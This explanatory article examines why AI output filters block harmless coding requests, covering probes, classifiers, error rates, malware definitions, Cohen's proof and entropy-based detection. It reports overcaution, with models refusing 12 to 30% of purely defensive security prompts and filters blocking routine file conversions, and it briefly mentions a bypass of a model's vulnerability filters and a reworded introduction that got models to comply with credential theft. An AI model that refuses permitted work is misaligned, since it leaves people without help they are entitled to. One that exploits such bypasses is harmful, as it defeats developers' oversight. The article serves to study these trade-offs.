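# Why harmless code sets off malicious-code filters in AI systems

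## How AI output filters look for malicious code

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use automatic checks to keep people from producing malware (software built to do harm, such as ransomware or a password stealer) and other attack code with them. One such check, the output filter, scans the model's replies, usually together with the user's request, and can block, reroute or flag them. Output filters also stop some ordinary programming work.

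In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a thread on the support forum for the AI code editor Cursor, a programmer named Eric described asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to fix files in his own project. Some were in UTF-16, but his rules allowed only UTF-8 (two ways of storing text as bytes). Opus found over 160 such files and began to fix them, then stopped with a message that Anthropic had blocked the request under its usage policy. A later request to write documentation for the project was also blocked. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the blocks came from Anthropic's content filter, but had no further details. They suggested trying again because the same content sometimes passes on a second attempt.

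Another user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that the same message appeared when he asked for a flag to be changed from true to false. If that is accurate, the wording of the request is very unlikely to be the cause. A coding assistant also sends open files and earlier messages with the request, and something in those may have triggered the filter, but neither user found out what the trigger was.

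### The path of one coding request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a login page that rejects correct passwords. The prompt is the first thing a filter can check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers only this check, on prompts sent to Google's Gemini models.

The model then writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A filter can score this text as it appears, or hold back a section and check it before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes filters that cover both user requests and model output.

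A coding assistant that works as an agent also issues tool calls, which are instructions to open a file, run a command or start a program. To repair a login page, it might search the code for every place that handles passwords, start a test server and send it two hundred wrong passwords in a row. On its own, the last step could look like an attempt to break in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's coding models, describes a monitor that reads prompts, tool calls and outputs.

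The filter usually gives the material it reads a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely the material resembles examples that the developer has labelled harmful, not the user's character. Researchers at the AI company Reflection AI built a filter that computes a new score at every token. Their paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), shows the score for one harmful request climbing from near zero within 19 tokens. In their tests, a passage's score is its highest token score, so one suspicious stretch is enough to flag the passage.

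The filter raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, often written τ. A lower τ catches more attacks but also stops more harmless work. Developers make this trade-off differently. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. OpenAI required the first stage of its monitor to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. Anthropic deliberately lets its filters trigger on requests that it knows are likely harmless, a range it calls the safety margin.

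The simplest response to an alarm is to block the request. Another is fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic, for example, sends blocked Fable 5 requests to its older model Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a flagged request may take longer while an additional check runs. The user can wait or retry with a faster, weaker model. If the response fails the check, the user gets a notice that the content can't be shown.

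A flagged request can also affect later ones. OpenAI counts strikes against accounts, and its help page says that a series of potentially risky requests can lead to additional checks on every request from the account for a time, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher result for companies that build products on its models. If such a company does not identify which end user sent each request, suspicious traffic above a certain threshold can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily. A programmer's harmless request may therefore be checked or blocked because of other requests, perhaps from a stranger.

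### Four kinds of detector

The oldest way to produce a verdict is a list of fixed rules. An antivirus signature, for example, is a string of bytes or a combination of strings that analysts have found in known malware, and the scanner searches each new file for it. Rules run fast, and a person can see why one fired. But they miss malware that no rule describes, and they flag harmless files that contain the same strings. OpenAI (2026) describes fixed rules for Codex that let common commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run without approval, and that can stop dangerous commands or hold them for review. These rules control what the agent may do on a machine rather than detect malware, but a programmer whose command fails may not notice the difference.

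Classifiers trained on labelled examples don't need such a list. Developers collect material, label each item harmful or harmless, and adjust a small model until its scores agree with the labels. They don't specify which traits the classifier should use, so it can rely on a shortcut feature, a trait that goes with malware in the training data but has no necessary link to harmful behaviour. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report using safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that score how likely an exchange is to fall into a forbidden category. These classifiers can flag more than they are meant to, as in a case from June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from naming. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag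 harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A probe is also a classifier, but its input is the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model computes in order to choose each token. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all the tokens of the prompt. This takes very little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in its Gemini products, according to Kramár and colleagues, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic uses them on Claude.

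Programming is a difficult case for probes. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble defensive security requests and somewhat resemble plain coding requests, which are far more common. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One common design, which takes a weighted average across all tokens, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Coding sessions get long quickly because they include whole files.

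The remaining method is a prompted classifier, in which a language model judges the conversation according to the developer's written instructions. In principle, it can take the purpose of the work into account, which byte-pattern matching cannot. OpenAI reports using a language model that reasons about each exchange and assigns it to a category from a list of cyber threats. However, Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

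Developers therefore combine methods. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold, counts as harmful if the score is at or above the upper one, and goes to a language model only if the score is in between. The language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI's cascade instead uses a fast classifier to check only whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and sends everything that does to the reasoning model. The login repair would probably go there too, because it is about passwords.

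It is still unclear which method is most accurate. Alfano and colleagues tuned their detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. But a language model also supplied the labels, so the figures partly measure agreement with that model. If its reasoning could lead to either verdict, the passage got no label and was left out of the score. These borderline passages would probably produce many false alarms on ordinary security work.

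### Counting the errors

A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a filter flags something harmless. The table gives invented counts for a filter that checks 100,000 coding requests.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that set off an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that set off an alarm, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

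In this table, the filter leaves 99% of harmless requests alone, yet eleven out of every twelve alarms are wrong. This is possible because the false-positive rate is a share of the harmless requests, which are very numerous, while precision is a share of the much smaller number of alarms. If half of the 100,000 requests were harmful and the filter worked just as well on each kind, it would raise 45,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, and its precision would be almost 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of harmful and harmless requests it was measured on.

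On user prompts, the reasoning model in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex monitor had a published recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. On the assistant's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four alarms on responses were wrong. OpenAI built this test from difficult material, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that cybersecurity experts labelled by hand. Precision on live traffic could be higher or lower, and the published figures don't show which. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer there, which lowers precision, but most harmless requests are also far easier to recognise, which raises it. OpenAI states that it favoured high recall over precision and that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk use.

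Error rates also depend on what is counted. Alfano and colleagues count harmful passages for recall but whole sessions for false alarms, and a session contains many passages. This choice makes a large difference for agents. If a filter checked each of 100 steps independently, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless session would have a 63% chance of at least one. Real checks on one session are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a job like Eric's, with 160 files to convert, gives a filter many more chances to raise a false alarm than a single question does. The forum reply's advice to work in batches of 10 to 20 files is consistent with this, although batching does not reduce the total number of files.

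### What antivirus records can contribute

Antivirus companies have dealt with a very similar problem since the 1980s. They must also decide whether code is harmful and how many harmless programs they are willing to block by mistake. Their record is much easier for outsiders to study. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that submits it to dozens of engines (antivirus scanners from different vendors) and lists each one's verdict. Researchers can run thousands of files through it, including software known to be harmless (goodware), and count the mistakes. An AI filter runs inside its developer's service, and most of what outsiders know about its errors comes from the developer or from people's complaints.

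The comparison with antivirus scanners is limited, partly because the two tools examine different material. Antivirus scanners mostly receive compiled files, which are programs translated into machine instructions. These files lack the programmer's comments and often the names of variables and functions. An output filter receives source code and the conversation around it, which provide more evidence but also more that can trigger a false alarm, such as the word "exploit" in a comment. Antivirus findings about files whose contents a scanner cannot read should therefore apply only weakly to readable code.

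A scanner also classifies a file the same way whoever sends it, whereas a filter handles a request in context. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come with the same code from someone who wants to patch the program or someone who wants to break into it. Debugging is less ambiguous, and Anthropic lists it as a harmless use and regards any block on it as a likely false positive. For cases in between, reasonable people can disagree about whether an alarm was false, and antivirus statistics offer little help in deciding.

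Finally, malware scanners check existing files, often with identical copies on many computers. When a vendor learns that it has flagged a harmless program, it can add that exact file to a list of safe files and correct the error for everyone. An AI output filter checks code that a model writes on demand. The same request can produce different code the next time, with a different score, and that code won't be on any list of known safe files. Developers have to estimate the filter's false-positive rate from samples of traffic or from tests they write themselves, and the estimate depends heavily on which requests they choose.

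## Whether code can be malicious in itself

To count a filter's false alarms, someone first has to decide which code was harmless. This is hard because people use "malicious" to mean at least four different things. It can describe the text of the code, as when a scanner finds a string known from ransomware. It can describe the code's behaviour when it runs. It can describe the intention of the person who wrote or runs the code. It can also describe a lack of consent, when code does something to a computer that the owner did not agree to.

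Published definitions of malware mix behaviour and intention. Microsoft's guide to how it classifies software defines malware by its behaviour, as code that compromises the user's security, but also mentions intention, saying that malware generally aims to trick or defraud people. Microsoft has a separate class, "unwanted software", for programs that don't get the user's consent or don't leave the user in control. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner deliberately installed, or a program that the user knowingly accepted as a trade-off.

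### Four pairs of programs

Disk encryption and ransomware can share nearly all their code. The FBI's *Mamba Ransomware Weaponizing DiskCryptor*, an alert from March 2021, describes attacks on local governments, transport agencies and businesses that used DiskCryptor, a free program for encrypting a whole disk. The FBI calls DiskCryptor "not inherently malicious". According to TechTarget, the attackers wrapped it in another program that installs it and starts the encryption in the background, and only they have the password. Someone who encrypts their own laptop with DiskCryptor runs the same encryption code and gets the same scrambled disk. The attack differs in who knows the password and whether the owner agreed. A scanner could detect the attackers' wrapper, but a company's IT department might ask for a similar program, such as a script that encrypts every company laptop without interrupting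 staff.

Remote support software works the same way as a remote-access trojan, a type of malware that lets an intruder operate someone else's computer. Both send a picture of the screen to a distant person and pass that person's mouse movements and keystrokes back. Microsoft defines a backdoor as malware that gives "malicious hackers" remote access and control, so the definition depends on who has that access. Some differences do show in the code. Microsoft expects legitimate software to indicate when it is active and to let the user stop it, whereas a trojan usually hides. However, a fraudster can lie to a victim over the phone to get them to agree to install an ordinary, visible support tool, which has nothing suspicious in its code.

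At least one real keylogger, a program that records what a person types, had no known bad intention behind it. In 2017 the Swiss security company modzero examined an audio driver that HP shipped on more than two dozen laptop and tablet models. *Unintended/Covert Storage Channel for sensitive data in Conexant HD Audio Driver Package* (modzero, 2017) explains that the driver watched every keystroke to detect when the user pressed the mute key, which is a normal way to build a shortcut. But a later version also wrote every keystroke, including passwords, to a file that any user of the computer could read. modzero found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately and blamed negligence, which it said made the software "no less harmful". HP's first fix switched the logging code off without removing it. *Keylogger in Hewlett-Packard Audio Driver* (Schroeder, 2017) estimated that, at that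 stage, about one more line of code would turn the driver into key-logging malware. HP then removed the logging altogether.

An updater contacts a server, checks for a newer version of a program, downloads it and runs it. Microsoft defines a downloader as malware that downloads other malware. The two can be identical except for the address they contact. Whoever controls that address can replace a harmless file with a harmful one after a scanner has approved the program. A well-designed updater also checks a digital signature before it runs the new file, but many harmless hobby projects skip this step.

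In all four pairs, the text and most of the behaviour are the same. The intention or the consent differs, except with the HP driver, where the difference is hard to classify. Code can still be malicious in itself in a limited sense, if hardly any computer owner would agree to what it does. One example is a program that copies itself across a network, encrypts every disk it reaches and then demands payment. A researcher might run it on an isolated test machine, but very few people have a reason to ask for it.

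### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

Behaviour might seem the safest basis for a filter because what a program does is a matter of fact. Yet no detector can always work out that fact in advance. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses. His argument has the following steps:

1. A virus is a program that infects other programs, which means that it changes them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.
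2. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program at all, D finishes and answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
3. D is itself a program, so another program can contain it and run it on any code, including that other program's own code.
4. Someone can therefore write a program, C, that runs D on C. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
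5. If D answers "virus", C never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", C infects a program, so D is wrong again.
6. D is wrong about C in both cases, which contradicts step 2. So no perfect detector exists.

Evans reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Any program P can be modified by redirecting its file changes to temporary copies, so that P itself can't infect anything, and adding an infection step at the end. The modified program infects something only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing showed is impossible to do for every P. Similar proofs cover almost any other program behaviour.

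Step 2 makes the proof hard to apply to real filters, because it requires a correct answer for every possible program. If D may be wrong about some programs, or may answer "unknown", the contradiction disappears. C exists only to defeat D, and programmers don't write such programs by accident. Evans points out that a detector could be right nearly all the time. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, although someone can also write a virus that evades any particular detector. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces the yes-or-no question with an assessment of security risk, which a program can always compute for a large class of behaviours. Cohen's proof also doesn't show how often a detector will be wrong, so it can't explain why a filter blocked Eric's file conversion.

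Cohen's definition of a virus doesn't mention harm, so even a perfect virus detector would flag some harmless software. He describes a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses programs to save disk space and attaches itself to each one so that it can unpack them later. He also points out that a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen wrote that detecting viruses by what they do requires first defining which uses of a system are legitimate.

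### Software that is only "potentially unwanted"

Antivirus companies have had to write such definitions, and they usually call programs that are objectionable but not malware potentially unwanted applications or programs. Microsoft's version includes software that shows advertisements outside its own window and installers that offer unrelated extra programs. Two of its categories, file-sharing programs that use torrents and programs that mine cryptocurrency, apply only to business customers. The same mining program can therefore be unwanted on an office computer and acceptable at home. Microsoft has said that some miners are not malicious but may be unauthorised on company networks, where they use up computing resources. F-Secure, another antivirus company, gives the example of a network monitor that is useful to the administrator of an office workstation but undesirable to its user.

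A security company can start flagging a competitor's product by changing its criteria for what to flag. Enigma Software and Malwarebytes sell competing security programs, and for eight years neither flagged the other's. According to the legal blog post *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), which draws on an appeals court ruling, Malwarebytes revised its criteria in late 2016 to include any program that, in its view, users did not seem to like. Its scanner immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had acted to hurt a competitor.

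In 2023 the appeals court considered which of the scanner's labels could count as false statements of fact. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the decision, also titled *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, the majority held that "malicious" and "threat" are factual claims when a security company makes them about software, while "potentially unwanted" is an opinion. The majority relied on a dictionary that defines malware by its author's intent to disrupt or damage. Judge Bumatay dissented because he saw all the labels as judgements about a spectrum with no clear line. He noted that the majority's own examples of malware included adware, which some people accept in return for free software. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether Enigma's programs were harmful. *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, a critical legal commentary,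 reports that in June 2024 a lower court allowed the claims about "malicious" and "threat" to proceed.

The majority's view works well for ransomware, where evidence of what the program does would persuade almost anyone that it is malicious. Bumatay's view works better for adware, because people can agree on everything the program does and still label it differently.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

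AI developers write their own definitions. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Two of them cover dual-use requests, meaning those useful for both defence and attack.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing, improving or debugging malware; moving stolen data; obfuscation; packing | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it); writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
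| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; log analysis; malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits some activities mainly because they help attackers far more than defenders, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. It doesn't require proof of bad intentions before prohibiting them. For high-risk dual use, it says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. That difference is a matter of consent, which a classifier usually can't confirm from the conversation.

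Some work is hard to classify as permitted or prohibited. Anthropic lists obfuscation (rewriting code so that it is hard to read) and packing (compressing or encrypting a program so that it unpacks itself when run) under "defense evasion", so it may mean only code that hides from security software. But legitimate companies also pack and obfuscate their products, and it is unclear how the rule applies to a game studio that wants to protect its licence check. Anthropic also treats reverse engineering malware, or working out what a malicious program does without its source code, as benign, but prohibits debugging malware. An analyst who has to fix a broken sample so that it runs and can be studied is arguably doing both.

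OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex sorts requests into three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational requests that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and the use of an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities, as long as the request doesn't involve stealing data, deploying malware or causing other damage. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or supplying working malware, so the definition of this worst category depends partly on consent.

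Anthropic considers malware reverse engineering benign, while OpenAI includes it among the uses of its Trusted Access programme, which gives vetted users access to high-risk dual-use capabilities. Blocking an analyst who is studying a virus is therefore probably a false positive by Anthropic's definition, but could be a correct alarm by OpenAI's. The same request can also change category over time. Once other widely available models can find a certain kind of flaw, finding it moves from Anthropic's high-risk category to its low-risk one.

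### A thousand identical requests

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a coding assistant, in the same words, to write a network scanner, a program that lists the computers on a network and the services they offer. 990 are administrators who want to find and close openings, and 10 are intruders who want to use them. A filter that reads only the request gives all 1,000 copies the same score, so at any threshold it either blocks the 990 administrators or lets the 10 intruders through. Blocking half the requests at random would stop about 5 intruders and 495 administrators, the same ratio of 1 to 99. A better classifier wouldn't help either, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the two groups. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues more generally that the harm from such requests depends on who asks and why, so a system that analyses only content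 has to make arbitrary choices.

In this example, blocking is worthwhile only if letting one intruder through does more than 99 times as much harm as turning away one administrator. That is hard to believe for a network scanner, because intruders can easily find a free one or turn to another AI model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a Scale AI test with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them, while every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%. If only one model can find a certain kind of vulnerability, though, the intruder has no substitute and the factor of 99 is easier to reach.

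Harmless and malicious requests for similar code often differ in their wording. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a few extra words can change how much a model would contribute to an attack. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants exploits for those flaws, the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user wants it to find targets and run the exploits against them, it would be doing nearly all of the work. Oathout and colleagues likewise treat a working scanner as a medium-severity failure when the user asked to check their own code and as a critical one when the user named a target.

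Even a weak clue can greatly improve a filter's results. Suppose that 5 of the 10 intruders ask for a scanner that leaves no trace in the target's logs, and that 5 of the 990 administrators do so too, perhaps to test their own alarms. A filter that blocks only these 10 requests stops half of the intruders and turns away 5 administrators instead of 990. A coding agent provides more clues, such as the files it has open, the addresses it scans and what the user asked for an hour earlier. But intruders can learn to avoid some of these clues. If they leave out the remark about logs, their requests are again identical to the administrators'. The argument therefore fails when intruders are careless, though it holds much better when they are careful.

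Users can also try to supply the missing context by stating that they have permission, but in one study the models refused such requests more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were for defence, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. When the user claimed to be authorised or mentioned the competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, against 11.6% without such a claim. The researchers then rewrote the refused prompts to remove the claim, and the rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so harder tasks alone are less likely to explain the difference.

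Those refusals came from the models' own training, not from a separate output filter, and newer models may behave differently. The study also found that the refusals depended on more than keywords. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

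The effect of stating authorisation isn't necessarily a failure, although Campbell and colleagues regard it as one. Suppose that one in ten of the 990 administrators mentions having permission, and that 9 of the 10 intruders do, because they expect a refusal. Then 9 of the 108 people who claim permission are intruders, or about 1 in 12, compared with 1 in 892 of those who don't. In that case, a filter should treat the claim as a sign of higher risk. Every prompt in the study came from a defender, so the study can't show how often real attackers make such claims.

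Linder and colleagues would ignore stated intentions because anyone can invent them. They found that three leading models refused a request to collect password files from cloud storage and erase the logs, but complied with a request for the same actions that had a different introduction. They would instead consider, among other things, how often legitimate users make such a request. This helps people doing ordinary work, but it penalises the rare administrator with an unusual, good reason. Wybitul prefers evidence that is hard to fake, such as identity checks and professional certificates. Such evidence would distinguish among the 1,000 requests in a way that their text can't, although an intruder may still gain access to an administrator's account.

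### Three kinds of disputed block

Users call almost any unwelcome block a false positive, so the term covers three different events. In one, the detector misclassifies the material. This probably happened to Eric if nothing else in his project was objectionable, because converting a file isn't an attack under either company's categories. Better training data or a different threshold could fix this kind of error.

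In other cases the detector works as intended and the user objects to the policy. A penetration tester with a signed contract may ask Fable 5 for an exploit and be blocked. The tester has done nothing wrong, but Anthropic meant to block the request, and a more accurate detector would block it more reliably. Only a different policy, or a way to verify the tester's authorisation, would help. Blocks on benign work within Anthropic's safety margin fall somewhere between a detector's misreading and a policy choice.

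Informed people also disagree about the correct label for some blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that its experts may disagree about edge cases even after training with a shared set of categories. When it paid testers to find harmful material that its monitor had missed, it counted a report only if expert labellers agreed, and 132 of 279 reports qualified. The other 147 may include mistakes as well as real disagreements. Oathout and colleagues warn that without written scoring rules, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether there is a problem. Retraining a classifier can't settle such a dispute, because someone has to choose the label before training starts.

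These distinctions can change a published error rate considerably. Suppose users complain about 100 blocks. In 30 the detector misread the code, in 50 it applied the policy correctly, and in 20 the reviewers can't agree. The users would count 100 false positives, while the developer could report anything from 30 to 50, depending on how it labels the disputed cases. The message Eric received mentioned only the usage policy, so he couldn't tell which kind of block he had hit.

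## Packing, obfuscation and entropy as signs of malware

A filter can detect code that is hard to read, but not the programmer's intentions. Malware authors often disguise their programs, so scanners have long treated disguised or random-looking contents as a warning sign. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 also prohibit requests for obfuscation and packing. But harmless software uses the same techniques, so the sign is useful only if it is much more common in malware.

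### Five ways to transform code

| Method | Usual purpose | What a reader of the file sees | What has to happen before the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Make data smaller | Random-looking bytes | Another program decompresses it |
| Encryption | Keep data from anyone without the key | Random-looking bytes | Someone with the key decrypts it |
| Packing | Make a program smaller, or hide it, while keeping it ready to run | A short unpacking routine and a large block of random-looking bytes | The program unpacks itself |
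| Obfuscation | Make code hard to understand | Working code that is difficult to follow | Nothing |
| Minification | Make source code smaller | Working code with short names and few spaces | Nothing |

People often confuse packing with obfuscation. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by whether the original code could run as stored. A packed file stores that code compressed, encrypted or otherwise encoded, so the program has to recover it before running it. Obfuscated code can run as it is, even if it is hard for a person to follow.

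Minified and obfuscated code can also look alike. A minifier might shorten `function priceWithTax(price) { return price * 1.2; }` to `function p(n){return 1.2*n}`, cutting it from 52 characters to 27. The new names tell a reader less, but only as a side effect. An obfuscator might instead give the function a long meaningless name, compute 1.2 from other numbers and add instructions that do nothing, which usually makes the code longer.

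### How a packed program runs

A packer takes a finished program, compresses or encrypts it, and stores the result in a new file together with an unpacking routine. When someone opens a simple packed program, the following happens:

1. The operating system loads the file into memory and starts the unpacking routine, because the packer has made that routine the program's starting point.
2. The routine finds the packed block. If the block is encrypted, the routine also reads or computes the key.
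3. It decompresses or decrypts the block and writes the original instructions into memory.
4. It reconnects the original program to the system functions it needs, such as those for opening files.
5. It jumps to the first of the original instructions, and the program runs as it would have done without packing.

The file on disk stays packed throughout, so a scanner that only reads the file finds just the routine and the block. A scanner that checks the computer's memory after step 3 can find the original code, though some packers make this harder. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes six levels of packer complexity. At the lowest level, one routine unpacks everything, as in the popular free packer UPX. At the highest, the program unpacks as little as one instruction at a time.

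*Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) concludes that even advanced scanners can't reliably determine whether a packed file is harmful without unpacking it or running it in a simulated computer. Either step takes much more computing power than reading the file, so developers have a strong incentive to make scanners treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

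### Why honest developers do this

The oldest reason for packing code is to make it smaller. Packing began as a way to save disk space, and minification still makes web pages load faster. In a test in O'Reilly's *High Performance Web Sites*, an older book on web speed, minification cut a large script's load time by 30%, from 1,092 milliseconds to 761, and a small script's by 17%.

Companies also obfuscate code to keep competitors from copying it. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, is especially easy to copy because the server sends the source code to every visitor. *CASCADE* (2025), a Google paper on reversing obfuscation, lists proprietary algorithms and sensitive details such as network addresses among the things developers legitimately protect.

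Developers also pack or obfuscate harmless programs to enforce licences. A trial version that stops working after 30 days must contain a date check, and anyone who can find that check can remove it. Packing or obfuscating the program makes the check harder to find. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), a study of malware classifiers, also lists resistance to tampering among the benefits for ordinary developers.

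Some developers accept much larger and slower programs in exchange for this protection. *JSProtect* (2025) examined small games inside the Chinese app WeChat and found that conventional obfuscation could expand 20 MB of code to more than 200 MB. The obfuscated games ran at 40% to 80% of their original frame rate. People who design scanners therefore can't assume that these drawbacks will deter developers of harmless software from heavy obfuscation.

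### What entropy measures

Compressed and encrypted data look random, and entropy puts a number on that appearance. Claude Shannon's formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the data that consists of one particular symbol, and Σ means adding up the results for all symbols that occur. The answer is in bits per symbol. In the string AAAB, for example, A has a share of 3/4 and B a share of 1/4. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. A string of four As scores 0, because nothing about the next letter is uncertain.

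Entropy is highest when all k possible symbols are equally common, in which case the formula reduces to log₂ k. A byte can have 256 values, so random bytes reach log₂ 256, or 8 bits per byte. Programmers often write such data as text, using base64 (64 different characters) or hexadecimal (16). Base64 text can reach at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character, and hexadecimal at most 4. The same random data can therefore score 8, 6 or 4 depending on how it is encoded.

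Real files fall in between. Mantovani and colleagues found an average entropy of about 6.2 in the instruction sections of 1,000 ordinary Windows program files, and they cite an average of 4.7 for English text. They also note that popular tools treat entropy above 7.0 as a sign of packing.

That threshold does not work well for source code. Standard English text files use 95 printable characters, so ignoring line breaks and tabs, they can't score above log₂ 95, or about 6.6. A scanner with a threshold of 7.0 would never flag such a file. A scanner for source code needs a lower threshold, which can flag much more harmless material.

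Entropy also can't explain why Anthropic's filter stopped Eric's file conversion. UTF-16 stores each ordinary English character as two bytes, one of which is zero. The zeros make the file more predictable, so text with an entropy of 4.7 in UTF-8 has an entropy of only about 3.4 in UTF-16.

### Short strings score low

The entropy of a sample of n symbols can't exceed log₂ n bits, however random its source. It reaches that maximum when all n symbols differ, because each then has a share of 1/n. For 100 characters the maximum is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A string needs at least 128 symbols to reach 7.0 bits, and if it has exactly 128, they must all be different.

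Random strings usually score below the maximum entropy possible for their length, because some symbols repeat by chance. A hundred random bytes score about 6.3 on average, almost the same as a whole section of ordinary machine code. For 256 random bytes, the average is about 7.2. Some byte values come up several times and more than a third of the possible values never appear, so the measured distribution is less even than the source's.

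An entropy threshold set on whole files is too high for a short snippet. An encrypted message of 100 bytes always scores below 7.0, so a test with that threshold misses it. Lowering the threshold to 6.0 to catch the message also flags long stretches of normal machine code. A fairer test compares each string with typical random data of the same length and alphabet, but it still only measures how random the string looks.

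### Ordinary code that looks random

Many projects contain strings that would fail such a test. A web developer may embed a small image in a page as base64 text so that the browser doesn't have to fetch a separate file. The image is already compressed, so the base64 string looks close to random, and a test based on character counts can't easily distinguish it from an encrypted program written in base64.

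Cryptographic software has to contain some random-looking data. Its tests usually include a fixed key, a message and the correct encrypted result, so that programmers can check the code's output. Other projects store hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, to verify that downloads are intact. A common type of hash is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character, which is less than that of English prose. A scanner therefore needs a separate, lower threshold to detect random-looking hexadecimal, and that threshold would flag nearly every hash.

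Lookup tables show another weakness of the measure. AES, a standard encryption method, uses a table that contains each of the 256 byte values exactly once. Stored as bytes, this table scores 8, the highest possible value, although it is identical in every copy of AES. A list of the numbers from 0 to 255 in order also scores 8. Shannon's formula, applied to single bytes, does not depend on their order, so a predictable sequence can get the same score as encrypted data.

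Minifying a script removes spaces and shortens frequently used names, which takes out some of the most repetitive parts of the text. This tends to raise entropy, though not to the level of encrypted data.

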